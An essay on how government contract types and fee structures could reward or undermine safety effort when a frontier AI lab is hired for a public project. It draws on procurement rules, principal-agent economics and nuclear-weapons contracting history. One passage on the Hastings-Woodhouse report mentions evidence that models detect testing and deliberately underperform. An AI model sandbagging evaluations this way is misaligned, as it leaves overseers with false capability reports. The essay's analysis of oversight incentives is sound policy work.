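# Contract types and fee structures as incentives for safety in contracted AI development

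## How do governments pay contractors, and who bears the risk?

Governments often hire private companies and universities to carry out large technical projects. The United States has run most of its nuclear weapons work this way since the 1940s. A government, or several acting together, could similarly hire a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models) to build an advanced AI system for a public project, without taking over the company. In this arrangement, the lab is the contractor, and the customer is the government, agency or joint project that pays for the work.

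A government hiring an AI lab has to decide whether to buy a finished system or, for example, a year of skilled work, whatever that work produces. It also has to settle in advance who pays if the lab runs late or has to stop. A stop is a realistic possibility, because a model may become too dangerous to train further until its developers find a way to make it safe. Procurement officials call the main payment terms the contract type. These terms determine which side loses money if the plan fails, so they influence how fast the contractor works, how much it spends and how much care it takes.

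### Cost, price and fee

Cost is what the contractor spends on the work, including wages, electricity, computing hardware and subcontractors. Price is the total the customer pays. The fee is the contractor's profit, paid on top of its reimbursed costs. A fixed-price contract has no separate fee. The contractor keeps whatever remains of the price after paying its costs, and takes a loss if its costs exceed the price.

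Most US federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, whose current rewrite, the *FAR Overhaul*, includes a chapter with standard definitions of contract types. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the customer repays the contractor's allowable costs, meaning those that the contract's rules accept. The contract states an estimated total, and a contractor that spends more than that without approval does so at its own risk. US law forbids setting the fee as a percentage of actual cost, which would let a contractor earn more by spending more.

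### One project under five contracts

The following example uses invented figures but real contract mechanics. Suppose that a customer and a lab expect a project to cost $1 billion, for which the normal fee is $60 million, but it ends up costing $1.1 billion. The customer approves the extra spending and accepts all of it as allowable.

Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the customer reimburses the full $1.1 billion and adds the $60 million fee agreed at the start, for a total of $1.16 billion. The overrun doesn't change the lab's profit, because the fee changes only if the customer changes the work. These contracts come in two forms, and the difference would matter to a lab that had to stop halfway. In the completion form, the lab normally has to deliver a specified end product to earn the whole fee. In the term form, the customer buys a set level of effort over a set period and pays the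 fee at the end if it finds the work satisfactory. Whether months spent waiting for a safety problem to be solved would count as effort depends on how the parties word the contract.

A nominal fee is a token payment, such as one dollar, on a contract that reimburses all costs. If costs overrun to $1.1 billion, the customer pays $1.1 billion and one dollar. The lab earns the same dollar whether or not there is an overrun. The *FAR Overhaul* has no category with this name. Its nearest equivalent is the "cost contract", which reimburses costs and carries no fee. A contractor needs some reason other than the fee to take such work.

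Of the five contracts, only the award-fee contract leaves the size of the fee to the customer's judgement. Before the work starts, the customer writes a plan setting out its criteria and the maximum fee. At intervals, a board of officials reviews the contractor's work and recommends a figure, and a designated official then decides. Under the regulation, that decision is the government's alone. The National Academies' *Contract Management Metrics* (2021) reproduces the rating scale for a nuclear waste treatment plant at Hanford, in Washington State. On that scale, "excellent" earns 91 to 100 percent of the available fee, "good" 51 to 75 percent, "satisfactory" no more than 50 percent and "unsatisfactory" nothing. If the lab in the example could earn up to $60 million and the official rated it good, at 60 percent, it would receive $36 million, and the customer would pay $1.136 billion in total.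 But if the official decided that the lab had overspent on tests the customer was glad to have, the official might award 95 percent, or $57 million.

The Hanford plan also shows how a customer can tie part of a contractor's fee to safety. For 2017 the Department of Energy offered the builder, Bechtel, about $7.9 million in award fee, divided among seven objectives. Bechtel earned a little over half of the $2.4 million assigned to two of them, one for environment, health and safety and one for nuclear safety. Current federal rules require a plan's criteria to cover cost, schedule and technical performance, so a customer that wanted to reward caution in AI work would probably have to define it as a kind of technical performance.

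Under an incentive-fee contract, both sides agree in advance on a target cost, a target fee and a share ratio, which sets how they split each dollar above or below the target cost. Suppose the target cost is $1 billion, the target fee is $60 million, and the lab bears 20 cents of every extra dollar. A $100 million overrun then cuts the lab's fee by $20 million, to $40 million, and the customer pays $1.14 billion in total. Such contracts usually set a minimum and a maximum fee. The fee formula can also cover delivery dates or technical results, but US federal rules require every incentive contract to include an incentive or constraint on cost, so an American agency could not use a formula that rewarded safety and ignored spending.

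Under a fixed-price milestone contract, the customer pays set amounts for specified results. If the milestones total $1.06 billion, a lab that spends $1.1 billion loses $40 million. If it had spent $900 million, it would have kept $160 million. A lab that anticipated this risk would ask for a higher price at the outset, so the customer pays something for a certain price. The *FAR Overhaul* recommends firm fixed prices when the customer can clearly describe what it wants and establish a fair price before work begins. It also lets the customer add an award fee to a fixed price if the fee depends only on factors other than cost.

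| Contract type | Lab's result if the work costs $1.1 billion | Who bears extra cost | What the fee depends on | What the customer must be able to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | $60 million profit | Customer | A sum agreed at the start | Costs, and delivery of the product or the agreed effort |
| Nominal fee | $1 profit | Customer | Nothing: the fee is a token | Costs |
| Award fee | $36 million profit at a 60 percent rating | Customer, though the lab may earn less fee | The customer's judgement against a written plan | Costs, and overall performance well enough to justify a rating |
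| Incentive fee | $40 million profit | Both, by the share ratio | A formula agreed in advance | Costs against a credible target, and anything else in the formula |
| Fixed-price milestone | $40 million loss | Lab | No separate fee: profit is price minus cost | Whether each result meets its specification |

The table covers work that overruns but finishes. The contracts differ more when the work never finishes. Under cost reimbursement, the government pays the contractor's costs whether or not the work is completed, according to *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO considers such contracts high-risk partly for this reason, but the same arrangement protects a lab that has to halt a dangerous training run. A lab on fixed-price milestones keeps paying for staff and computing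 during the halt and receives nothing until it reaches the next milestone, unless the contract provides otherwise.

US policy currently favours fixed prices. The White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order of 30 April 2026, makes them the default and requires the head of an agency to approve large contracts of any other type. The threshold for approval is $10 million at most agencies and $100 million at the Department of War. The approval rule exempts research and development, so an American AI project could probably still choose among all five contracts. It would also have a good case for reimbursing costs, because the regulation allows cost reimbursement only when the customer cannot define the work or estimate its cost well enough to fix a price. Training an AI system more capable than any existing one seems to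 meet both conditions.

### Management and operating contracts

The closest existing model for a privately run public project may be the management and operating contract, under which an outside organisation runs a laboratory or plant that the government owns or controls. The Department of Energy, which told GAO that it was the only agency to use these contracts, inherited them from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In fiscal year 2015 the government spent almost $19 billion through 22 of them, nearly three-quarters of the department's spending. By fiscal 2023 the figure was about $36.7 billion, according to Executive Gov, a trade news site. One of the newest contracts is for Argonne National Laboratory, whose work includes supercomputing and nuclear reactors. A company formed with the University of Chicago will run the laboratory for another five years from October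 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*).

A management and operating contract determines who runs a facility, but the parties still have to choose a fee. In 2015, all 22 of these contracts reimbursed the contractor's costs and generally added an award or incentive fee.

Department officials gave GAO two main reasons for using the form. They thought the work was too complex, unusual and risky to buy at arm's length. They also found these contracts easier to manage with few staff. The department had about 13,000 employees at the time, while its contractors had about 94,000. The contracts describe the work broadly, which saves effort and lets the department redirect a laboratory quickly. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory spent about $810 million in 2015 under an 18-page description of work. The department can sometimes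 add or change requirements within weeks. The same flexibility would be useful to an AI project whose plans changed with every new model.

This arrangement makes the government dependent on the contractor. The department had awarded or extended five of the 22 contracts without competition, and another seven had drawn only one offer. The contracts lasted almost 13 years on average. The department also relied on the contractors' internal audits and other self-reported information to oversee them. *Subpart 17.6* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation acknowledges that the government often has little ability to replace such a contractor. It tells officials to secure broad and continuing rights to take part in technical and managerial decisions.

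James Ramey, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme before the Department of Energy existed, explained the reasoning behind these contracts in the 1960s. In *Economy in Government Contracting*, he wrote that the commission decided what to do and the contractor decided how, and he compared them to a board of directors and its manager. He conceded that a fixed fee gave the contractor no profit motive to save money. He thought it also gave no incentive to cut corners on safety, and that this and the better quality of work more than made up for the lost savings. Ramey was defending his own agency's practice while President Johnson's administration pressed for more fixed-price work, much as the White House does now, so his confidence is weak evidence that the contracts were safe. His reasoning about incentives doesn't depend on that confidence, however, and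 it is the main argument for paying a frontier lab in the same way.

A frontier lab would not easily fit the role of a management and operating contractor. *Subpart 17.6* describes these contractors as working in government-owned or government-controlled facilities and keeping the work largely separate from their other business. A lab that trained the public system in its own data centres, with the same researchers who build its commercial models, would meet neither condition. The government would have to supply the computing or take control of some of the lab's, and require a separate staff.

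### Safety effort, thresholds and pauses

Safety effort is work that lowers the chance or size of harm. At a nuclear plant, much of it is maintenance and inspection. At an AI lab, it includes testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, and reporting bad results promptly.

A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the people responsible judge that a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. One example is the ability to guide an amateur through every step of designing and using a biological weapon. A pause is a halt to training or deployment until the developer meets stated safety conditions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how thresholds and pauses might work together in a project, under direct US government control, to build AI that matches or exceeds humans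 at all cognitive tasks. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once, but a longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people. To resume, the team would have to present a board of technical experts with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. Hastings-Woodhouse expects such pauses to be necessary because developers may be able to train very advanced models before they can make a sound safety case for them. If she is right, a pause could last a long time, and a contract would need to state who pays for the idle staff and hardware.

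Safety effort is harder to pay for than cost control or punctuality because the customer cannot observe it as well. An auditor can check invoices, and anyone can check a delivery date. The National Academies committee that studied the Hanford contracts noted that it is difficult to specify measures for worker safety and safety culture. A customer can count the tests a lab runs but cannot tell from the count how hard the testers looked for trouble. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety when the feared event is rare. A lab with a 1 percent chance of disaster each year has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. A lab ten times safer has about a 99 percent chance, so the two records will usually look identical.

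Under an incentive fee, neglect can look like good management. Ramey worried that a contractor might come in under its cost target by skimping on plant maintenance, and saw that the commission would have to check for this carefully. AI adds a difficulty that reactors do not have, because Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can detect when they are being tested and may deliberately perform below their real ability. A lab could therefore test in good faith and report that a model is below the threshold when it is not. A customer that saw only the report could not distinguish this lab from a careful one with a safe model.

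## What does theory predict when safety is hard to measure?

Safety effort is hard to check, so a customer might pay a bonus for on-time delivery, which is easy to check, and trust the lab to stay careful. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why such a bonus can reduce care, even when the contractor values care for its own sake. Earlier models mostly gave a worker or contractor a single task, so stronger incentives led to more effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model includes several tasks, so a bonus for one can draw effort away from another.

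Holmstrom and Milgrom began with a dispute over paying schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of whatever the test covered. Some teachers went further and cheated. They mention one in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

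### A contractor with two tasks

A small example with invented numbers shows how the model works. A lab divides its effort between speed, t1, and safety, t2. The customer can measure speed and pays b for each unit of it. It cannot measure safety and pays nothing for it, but the lab's staff take professional pride in careful work, and that pride is worth 1 to the lab per unit of safety effort. The lab's cost of effort is

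½t1² + ½t2² + γt1t2

The squared terms make each extra unit of either kind of effort cost more than the one before. When γ is positive (here it is 0.5), the last term makes work on one task raise the cost of work on the other, as happens when the same engineers and computers have to do both.

The lab increases each kind of effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. For speed, that point is where b = t1 + γt2, and for safety it is where 1 = t2 + γt1. Solving the two equations together gives

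t1 = (b − γ)/(1 − γ²)

t2 = (1 − γb)/(1 − γ²)

Effort cannot fall below zero, so at rewards under 0.5 the lab makes no speed effort and its safety effort stays at 1. The last column of the table is the customer's benefit plus the lab's pride, minus the cost of effort, assuming that each unit of speed or safety is worth 2 to the customer.

| Reward for speed (b) | Speed effort (t1) | Safety effort (t2) | Net benefit to both sides |
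|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat fee) | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The lab's pride is the same in every row. Safety effort falls because the lab could earn more by spending that time on speed.

If speed were the lab's only task, the customer should set the reward at 2, which is what speed is worth to it. Because the lab also works on safety, that reward is the worst choice in the table, worse even than a flat fee. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, with risk left out, the best reward is the value of speed minus γ times the value of safety, or 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. If safety were worth 3 per unit, the best reward would drop to 0.5, and the customer might as well pay a flat fee. A government that fears a catastrophe presumably values safety very highly compared with speed, so on these assumptions it should lean towards flat pay. The best reward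 is lower still if the contractor dislikes risk and the measure of speed is noisy.

In a more extreme result, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be the best simple contract even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure punctuality but not attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. The builder likes working up to a point, so they will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage and divide their time as the owner asks. But because they can shift time freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to spend all their time on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that contracts for commercial buildings often do reward timely completion, which they attribute to commercial buyers' ability to specify and monitor quality. By the same reasoning, a schedule bonus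 for an AI lab would become less dangerous if safety tests became standard and trustworthy.

### What the result depends on

A higher reward for speed reduces safety effort only if the two tasks compete. If γ were zero, safety effort would stay at 1 whatever the customer paid for speed. If γ were −0.5, so that each task made the other easier, safety effort would rise from 1.67 to 2 to 2.67 as the reward for speed rose from 0.5 to 1 to 2. Some AI safety work is probably of this kind. For example, automated checks that catch a fault early in a training run may save both time and trouble. Pausing training, however, competes with speed because it delays the model. The tasks must also compete through the contractor's costs. The formula doesn't change if the customer finds safety more valuable in a system that arrives on time.

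The result also requires a motive for safety other than pay. If pride had no value in the example, a flat fee would produce neither safety effort nor speed effort. A flat fee can only protect care that people would already take. Ramey's defence of the Atomic Energy Commission's fixed fees, written decades before the formal model, has the same limit. The case for paying a frontier lab a flat fee therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that its managers and staff would take care without a safety bonus.

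The term b includes every reward for speed, whatever its source, which is probably a serious complication for frontier labs. A flat fee removes only the government's reward, which may be the smaller one. Faster progress on the public project may also help the lab's commercial products or its standing against rivals. If that advantage is worth 1 per unit of speed, safety effort under the flat fee is 0.67, and if it is worth 2, safety effort is zero.

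Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should restrict outside work most where performance on the main job is hardest to measure. An employer can safely let a salesperson on commission do other things during the day, because the commission gives the salesperson an incentive to return to selling. An official on a fixed salary has no comparable incentive. By this argument, a customer that paid a lab a flat fee would have a further reason to require a separate staff, and would also want to limit the lab's commercial use of the results.

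Ownership matters for a similar reason. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a worker who uses a valuable asset, such as a shop with a good reputation, whose change in value nobody can measure well. If the employer owns the asset, strong pay for current output encourages the worker to neglect it, so pay should be flat. If the worker owns it, the worker may spend too much time improving the asset and too little on current output, and so needs stronger pay for output. Hamburger chains are one of their examples. Franchisees, who own their restaurants' returns, pay the chain royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and keep the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. A lab that kept the model and the know-how after a public project would be closer to the franchisee, so the argument for paying it a flat fee would be weaker.

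A customer could also try to pay for safety directly, by rewarding good results on safety tests. But the original problem returns, because test results reflect only some of the safety work. A lab might train its model to pass the tests in the contract, much as the Greenville teacher prepared her pupils, and put less effort into finding dangers that the tests miss.

Splitting up the work may help more. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker incentives. A government could similarly reward a lab for progress and pay a separate organisation a flat fee to test its models. But Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that employers cannot always separate quality from output, and in AI development many choices that affect safety are part of building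 the model. An outside tester could examine a finished model for dangerous abilities, but the developer would still decide how to train it and how much to report during development.

### Cost-cutting that no contract forbids

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a contractor neglects safety because it puts its effort into other tasks. A contractor can also do harm by working hard to cut costs. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a private firm. They study services whose quality both sides can see but neither can prove in court, so no contract can fully specify it.

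In their model, the manager of a facility can look for ways to cut costs and ways to improve quality. Cutting costs lowers quality somewhat without breaching the contract. The crucial difference between public and private provision is who can approve changes that the contract doesn't mention. A private owner can cut costs without the government's permission, which a public employee needs for any change.

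Suppose a manager could spend $2 million worth of effort to find a saving of $10 million, but the saving would do $9 million of damage to quality. Counting the effort, society would lose $1 million. A private contractor on a fixed price would still go ahead, because it would keep the $10 million and bear none of the damage. A public employee would have to bargain with the government over the saving minus the damage, which is only $1 million. In the model, the two sides split such gains evenly, so the employee would get at most $500,000, too little to justify the effort.

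Now suppose that $4 million of effort could produce an improvement worth $10 million. The private contractor has to persuade the government to pay for the improvement and gets half its value, $5 million. That is more than the effort costs, so the contractor makes it. The public employee may get much less, because the government could take the idea and hire someone else to carry it out. If the government could get half the value without the employee, the employee's share is only $2.5 million, so the employee doesn't make the effort.

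Private firms therefore cut costs too much in this model, and public employees innovate too little. Private provision always costs less, but its quality may be higher or lower. Public provision does better when the damage from cost-cutting is nearly as large as the saving, and either innovation matters little or public employees have good reasons of their own to innovate. Hart and colleagues assume that the damage never exceeds the saving. A frontier lab that saved a few million dollars on testing could cause harm far greater than the saving, which would strengthen the case against letting it decide on such cuts alone.

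"The Proper Scope of Government" (1997) argues that prisons fit the conditions for public provision fairly well. Private prisons in the United States cost perhaps 10 percent less per prisoner than public ones at the time, mainly because of lower labour costs, and their contracts stipulated little about the quality of guards or the use of force. For example, the company ESMOR won a contract to run a detention centre in New Jersey for the immigration service with a low bid that assumed lower wages. It then hired former warehouse guards, which the contract allowed, and gave them less training than the contract required. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

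Hart and colleagues also cite a comparison of three prisons in Tennessee. Over 15 months, the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while the two public ones reported 21 and 51. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the sample is tiny and the state's own evaluators, who rated all three prisons highly, thought the prisons might have reported injuries differently.

The same theory favours private firms for weapons because, Hart and colleagues argue, a government can specify what a weapon must do and innovation in weapons design is enormously important. An advanced AI system seems to combine the difficult part of each case. Innovation matters at least as much as it does for weapons, but nobody can yet specify safe behaviour in a contract as precisely as the range of a missile. Under this model, whether a private lab should do the work seems to depend on how much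 of the system's safety the customer can write into the contract.

It also suggests two ways to make private work safer. The first is to use a cost-reimbursement contract. The model excludes cost-sharing, so the contractor keeps whatever it saves. Under cost reimbursement, the customer keeps most or all of the savings, so the lab has much less to gain from cutting its testing budget. The second is for the customer to keep the right to approve changes. Hart and colleagues say that this right may matter more than who owns the building, so government ownership of a laboratory does not guarantee safety if the private operator can make changes alone. The formal right is not enough by itself. The immigration service had officials on site at the ESMOR centre, but ESMOR told its guards not to share information with them, and the service did not fully enforce the contract even where it could have.

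### The case for weak cost incentives, and their price

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole asked what share of its costs a contractor should bear. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a background paper for Tirole's Nobel prize in economics, sets out their basic model, in which a government buys a single project from a firm. The government can see what the project cost, but not how hard the firm tried to save money or how efficient it was to begin with.

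If the government reimburses every dollar, the firm makes no effort to cut costs. If it pays a fixed price, the firm makes the right amount of effort, but the price has to be high enough for an inefficient firm to accept, so an efficient firm can claim to be inefficient and keep the difference. Laffont and Tirole showed that the government does best by offering a menu of contracts. Each firm announces the cost it expects, and the government pays it a lump sum plus a share of any overrun, both of which depend on that figure. The most efficient firm chooses a fixed price. Less efficient firms choose contracts under which the government bears part of the overrun, much as it does under the share ratio in an incentive-fee contract.

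In this basic model, the only possible bad outcome is a high cost. Laffont and Tirole later added quality that contracts cannot specify and courts cannot verify. The government then has to use the share of costs it repays both to keep costs down and to protect quality, and these goals conflict. A firm that bears more of its costs has a stronger reason to save money by lowering quality. Whether the government should respond by repaying a larger share depends on when buyers can see the quality.

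Buyers can judge the quality of what economists call a search good before they buy it. Better quality leads to higher sales, so the government can reward sales and still give the firm a strong incentive to control costs. With an experience good, buyers learn about quality only by using the product. A manager who cares mainly about current income can lower its quality without losing sales today, so a government that cares a lot about quality should use weak cost incentives. A manager who expected to compete for later contracts would have more reason to be careful.

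The safety of an advanced AI system looks like an extreme experience good, because the customer cannot fully judge it before delivery or, if failures are rare, for years afterwards. This makes Laffont and Tirole's result a fairly direct argument for reimbursing a lab's costs. But reimbursement also weakens the incentive to control those costs, and the resulting losses can be large. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a study of French public transport by Philippe Gagnepain and Marc Ivaldi, who estimated that cost-plus contracts lowered social welfare because operators did too little to control costs. American telephone companies under price caps, which let them keep any savings, charged lower rates on average and reported higher profits than companies whose regulators let prices follow costs. Some of that gap may exist because more efficient companies chose price caps, as theory predicts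 they would.

In an AI project, the waste would probably be idle or badly used computing, excess staff and slow progress. Slow progress could itself reduce safety if the project were meant to stay ahead of less careful developers.

The economist William Rogerson showed that, under certain assumptions, letting firms choose between a fixed price and full cost reimbursement captures at least three quarters of the benefit of offering a full menu of contracts. This choice would be simple to offer to AI labs, but it could be risky. In the basic model, a firm that expects low costs is efficient. When nobody can verify quality, a lab may instead expect low costs because it plans to do less testing, just as ESMOR could underbid a competitor by planning to pay its guards less. Such a lab would be drawn to the fixed price, so the least careful labs might end up with the strongest incentive to cut costs.

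### Evidence from buses, ambulances and elderly care

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence that firms design pay as their theory predicts. For example, electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, where each person's sales were hard to measure. This evidence is about which contracts firms choose, so to learn whether pay affects safety, researchers need to compare people who do the same work on different pay terms.

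The work of bus drivers in Santiago, Chile, is close to the two-task model. Until 2007, some drivers earned a sum for each passenger and others earned a fixed wage. *The War for the Fare* (Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz, 2015) compared the two systems on similar routes. Where drivers were paid per passenger, people waited 13 percent less time for a bus because the buses bunched together less, but the drivers had 67 percent more accidents per kilometre. Both results match the theory, which also predicts that flat pay leads to worse service. Drivers were not randomly assigned to the pay systems, so differences between the drivers or the bus companies could explain part of the gap in accidents, but probably not all of it, given its size.

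The ambulance service in Stockholm County offers a cleaner comparison. Some ambulances are run publicly and others by private firms, and which kind a patient gets is effectively random. *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) therefore compares similar patients. Private ambulances cost less and did better on what their contracts measured, such as response time. But their patients had a 1.4 percent higher risk of dying within three years, which Knutsson and Tyrefors put at 420 more deaths a year in total. They also found signs that the private firms had saved money on the quality of ambulance staff, the kind of cut Hart and colleagues had in mind.

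An official who looked only at the contracted measures would have concluded that the private ambulances were better. The harm was too small and too delayed to notice in individual cases, and detecting it took a large set of nearly random assignments. A government with one or two AI projects will never have data like that. The study compares types of owner, not types of fee, so it supports the general mechanism more than it supports any particular contract.

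Better contracts might prevent some of this. Stockholm has since changed its requirements for ambulance firms. *Procure Better*, a project at IFN, the Swedish research institute where Tyrefors works, is examining whether stricter terms and more expert buyers can avoid the low quality the theory predicts.

Elderly care in Sweden produced the opposite result. *Privatization and quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) studied death rates between 1990 and 2009, as the country opened such care to private providers. It compared changes in death rates where private provision arrived with changes elsewhere, and used a further comparison to remove unrelated trends. Death rates, which a care contract cannot easily cover, fell significantly with privatisation and the competition that came with it. So private provision does not always damage the quality that contracts leave out. Hart and colleagues'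 model allows for this because private firms may also innovate more, and Hart and colleagues expect competition to help where customers can judge quality and switch providers. A government that needs one of the few labs able to build a frontier system would be much less able to switch, so the ambulance result is probably the better guide.

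## Did contractors working for a nominal fee take more care?

Two large American companies worked in the nuclear weapons programme for decades for almost no fee, so their records offer a rough test of flat pay in dangerous work. The chemical company DuPont built the Hanford plutonium plant during the Second World War for one dollar. It then built the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, which made plutonium and tritium, and ran it on the same terms until 1989. The telephone company AT&T ran Sandia, a weapons engineering laboratory in New Mexico, from 1949 to 1993 for no fee.

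### Why the companies agreed

DuPont did not want the Hanford job because its directors doubted in 1942 that the process would work and feared an accident that could devastate the surrounding area, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. Critics had also called the company a war profiteer for selling gunpowder to the Allies in the First World War. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, told the directors that the President wanted the work done and that it could affect the outcome of the war. DuPont agreed, but insisted on a fee of one dollar. It did not receive the dollar until 1950, Time reported that year, because the government took so long to close the contract.

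By then the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a plant to make material for the hydrogen bomb. DuPont still feared the label "merchants of death", which dated from a 1934 Senate inquiry into the arms industry. Gillett, Reed and colleagues (2007), in *Savannah River Site Cold War Historic Property Documentation*, recount that the company's president, Crawford Greenewalt, would take the job only if President Truman personally asked. Truman did so in July 1950. The government agreed to pay all costs and to protect DuPont from legal liability, and DuPont gave up any patents arising from the work.

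AT&T received a similar letter from Truman in May 1949, four months after the Justice Department had filed an antitrust suit to break the company up. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988), a history published by Sandia, describes how AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, sought assurances that running the laboratory would not count against the company in court. He also insisted on taking no profit and no fee, since AT&T could have attracted the same bad publicity as DuPont. The lawsuit continued until 1956, although some people suspected that AT&T had taken the job to escape it. The settlement imposed strict regulation but let AT&T keep its manufacturing arm. The Department of Defense became AT&T's ally in its antitrust battles, so the government's goodwill may have been worth much more than a normal fee.

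The Atomic Energy Commission's negotiator, General James McCormack, wanted AT&T to accept a fee because he thought the commission could then criticise the company's work and make it "pay for blunders". AT&T refused. In return for working without a fee, it asked for the freedom to follow "good industrial practices" instead of a detailed list of allowable costs, and the commission agreed. The government also accepted liability for harm to third parties, even if AT&T's negligence caused it. The government could refuse to reimburse only costs arising from wilful misconduct or bad faith by senior officers.

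These terms gave the companies little financial reason either to hurry or to avoid an accident. AT&T even agreed not to profit from sales to Sandia, except sales of communications equipment, and this restriction lasted until 1983.

### What Ramey's argument assumed

Ramey defended flat fees in 1964 on the grounds that they gave contractors no reason to cut corners on safety, and DuPont's one-dollar fee is an extreme case. But his account of how the commission kept costs down without a profit motive weakens his argument. The commission compared what different contractors spent to make similar products and encouraged them to compete. When it expanded production in the 1950s, it welcomed the prospect of rivalry between DuPont and General Electric in making plutonium. Ramey thought it was natural to want to beat a competitor on cost, and he credited this competition with a significant part of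 the savings. A manager who wants to report lower costs than a rival has some reason to cut corners, even if the company earns nothing by it. A nominal fee removed the profit motive, but contractors still faced pressure to compete on cost and to meet the commission's production goals.

Ramey also relied heavily on supervision. He described how government staff, in offices beside the plants, watched operations frequently and spoke to the contractor every day. At Savannah River, however, a veteran of the government's office told Gillett and colleagues that only 25 to 30 of its roughly 200 people dealt with operations. William Mottel, who managed the plant for DuPont in the late 1970s, recalled that the company did not let officials into its facilities unless they were showing a visitor round. When a superintendent said he had just thrown two government men out, Mottel told him he had done the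 right thing. An official later complained that the government had a treaty with DuPont, not a contract.

The dollar fee probably made this worse, because the government could not threaten to cut it, while DuPont could credibly threaten to leave. McCormack had foreseen part of this problem. In the late 1970s some officials in Washington suspected DuPont of making a hidden profit. By Mottel's account, when the government's local manager raised this in a negotiation, a DuPont executive told him to tear up the contract, and the manager hastily replied that he did not want to lose the company.

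### A strong record on ordinary injuries

DuPont cared about safety long before its nuclear work. After an explosion killed 40 of its workers in 1818, the founder set basic safety rules that became a company tradition. At Savannah River, staff began every meeting by talking about safety and held the handrail on the stairs. DuPont paid cash prizes for useful suggestions, including ones about safety. Its radiation protection staff could stop work they considered unsafe, and they did not ultimately answer to production managers. A frontier lab could give its safety staff the same authority and independence under any type of contract.

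The Savannah River plant had an impressive safety record. Remick (1988) wrote in *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River* that one reactor had operated for 35 years without losing a working day to an accident. Gillett and colleagues report that only 48 workers received more than three rem of radiation in any one year between 1951 and 1988. In 1986 alone, 35 workers across the Department of Energy's sites exceeded that level. A study by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later found that the plant had exposed its neighbours to little radiation compared with natural background levels.

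This record shows that a company can work very carefully for almost no fee, but not that the fee made DuPont careful. DuPont already had a reputation for safety in its for-profit chemical business, and it deliberately managed Savannah River the same way as its commercial plants.

### The reactor restart of August 1988

The restart of Savannah River's P-reactor was a harder test, because something happened that the staff did not understand and they had to decide whether to stop. The Department of Energy had shut the reactor in April 1988 to check whether it could withstand an earthquake. It contained about 70 percent of the tritium it was due to produce. The department expected the work to take two weeks, but it took four months. Meanwhile, some of the tritium decayed into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons and so makes a chain reaction harder to sustain. No Savannah River reactor had ever stood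 idle for so long with so much tritium inside.

Before the restart, a DuPont engineer calculated how far the operators would have to move the control rods to start a chain reaction. He left out the helium and made other errors, and nobody at DuPont checked his work. On 7 August the operators reached the predicted position, but no chain reaction began. They told their supervisor, who discussed the discrepancy with the engineer and kept moving the rods until the reaction started about an hour later.

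J. Dexter Peach, a senior GAO official, described the incident to Congress the following month in *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River, S.C.* (1988). He said the gap between the prediction and the result was about one and a half times larger than any the site had seen. If whatever was suppressing the reaction had suddenly disappeared, power could have risen fast enough to damage the reactor seriously. DuPont's operations superintendent heard about the gap in a routine call that evening and did not consider it a safety issue. By the next morning the reactor had reached 90 percent of its permitted power. Then xenon, a by-product that also absorbs neutrons, built up and the power fell. The operators shut the reactor down early on 9 August.

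The department approved another restart the same day. It relied on DuPont's explanation, which accounted for only about half of the gap. The head of the department's local safety branch admitted that his group lacked the expertise to check the explanation. On 10 August the power rose slightly for an unknown reason, and an operator corrected it at once. The department's local office learned of this the next day from DuPont's daily report.

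Peach concluded with hindsight that neither workers nor the public had been in danger. He objected that the staff had continued without knowing what was wrong. The guidelines for commercial reactors would have required them to investigate immediately and shut down if they could not explain the gap. Investigators interviewed the staff a week later and found that they would do the same again.

Remick, who had led one of the investigations, thought the press had exaggerated the incident. He compared the rise in power on 10 August to a car's cruise control drifting from 50 to 51 miles per hour. That seems a fair description of the rise, but it does not address Peach's main criticism, which was about the decision to continue on 7 August.

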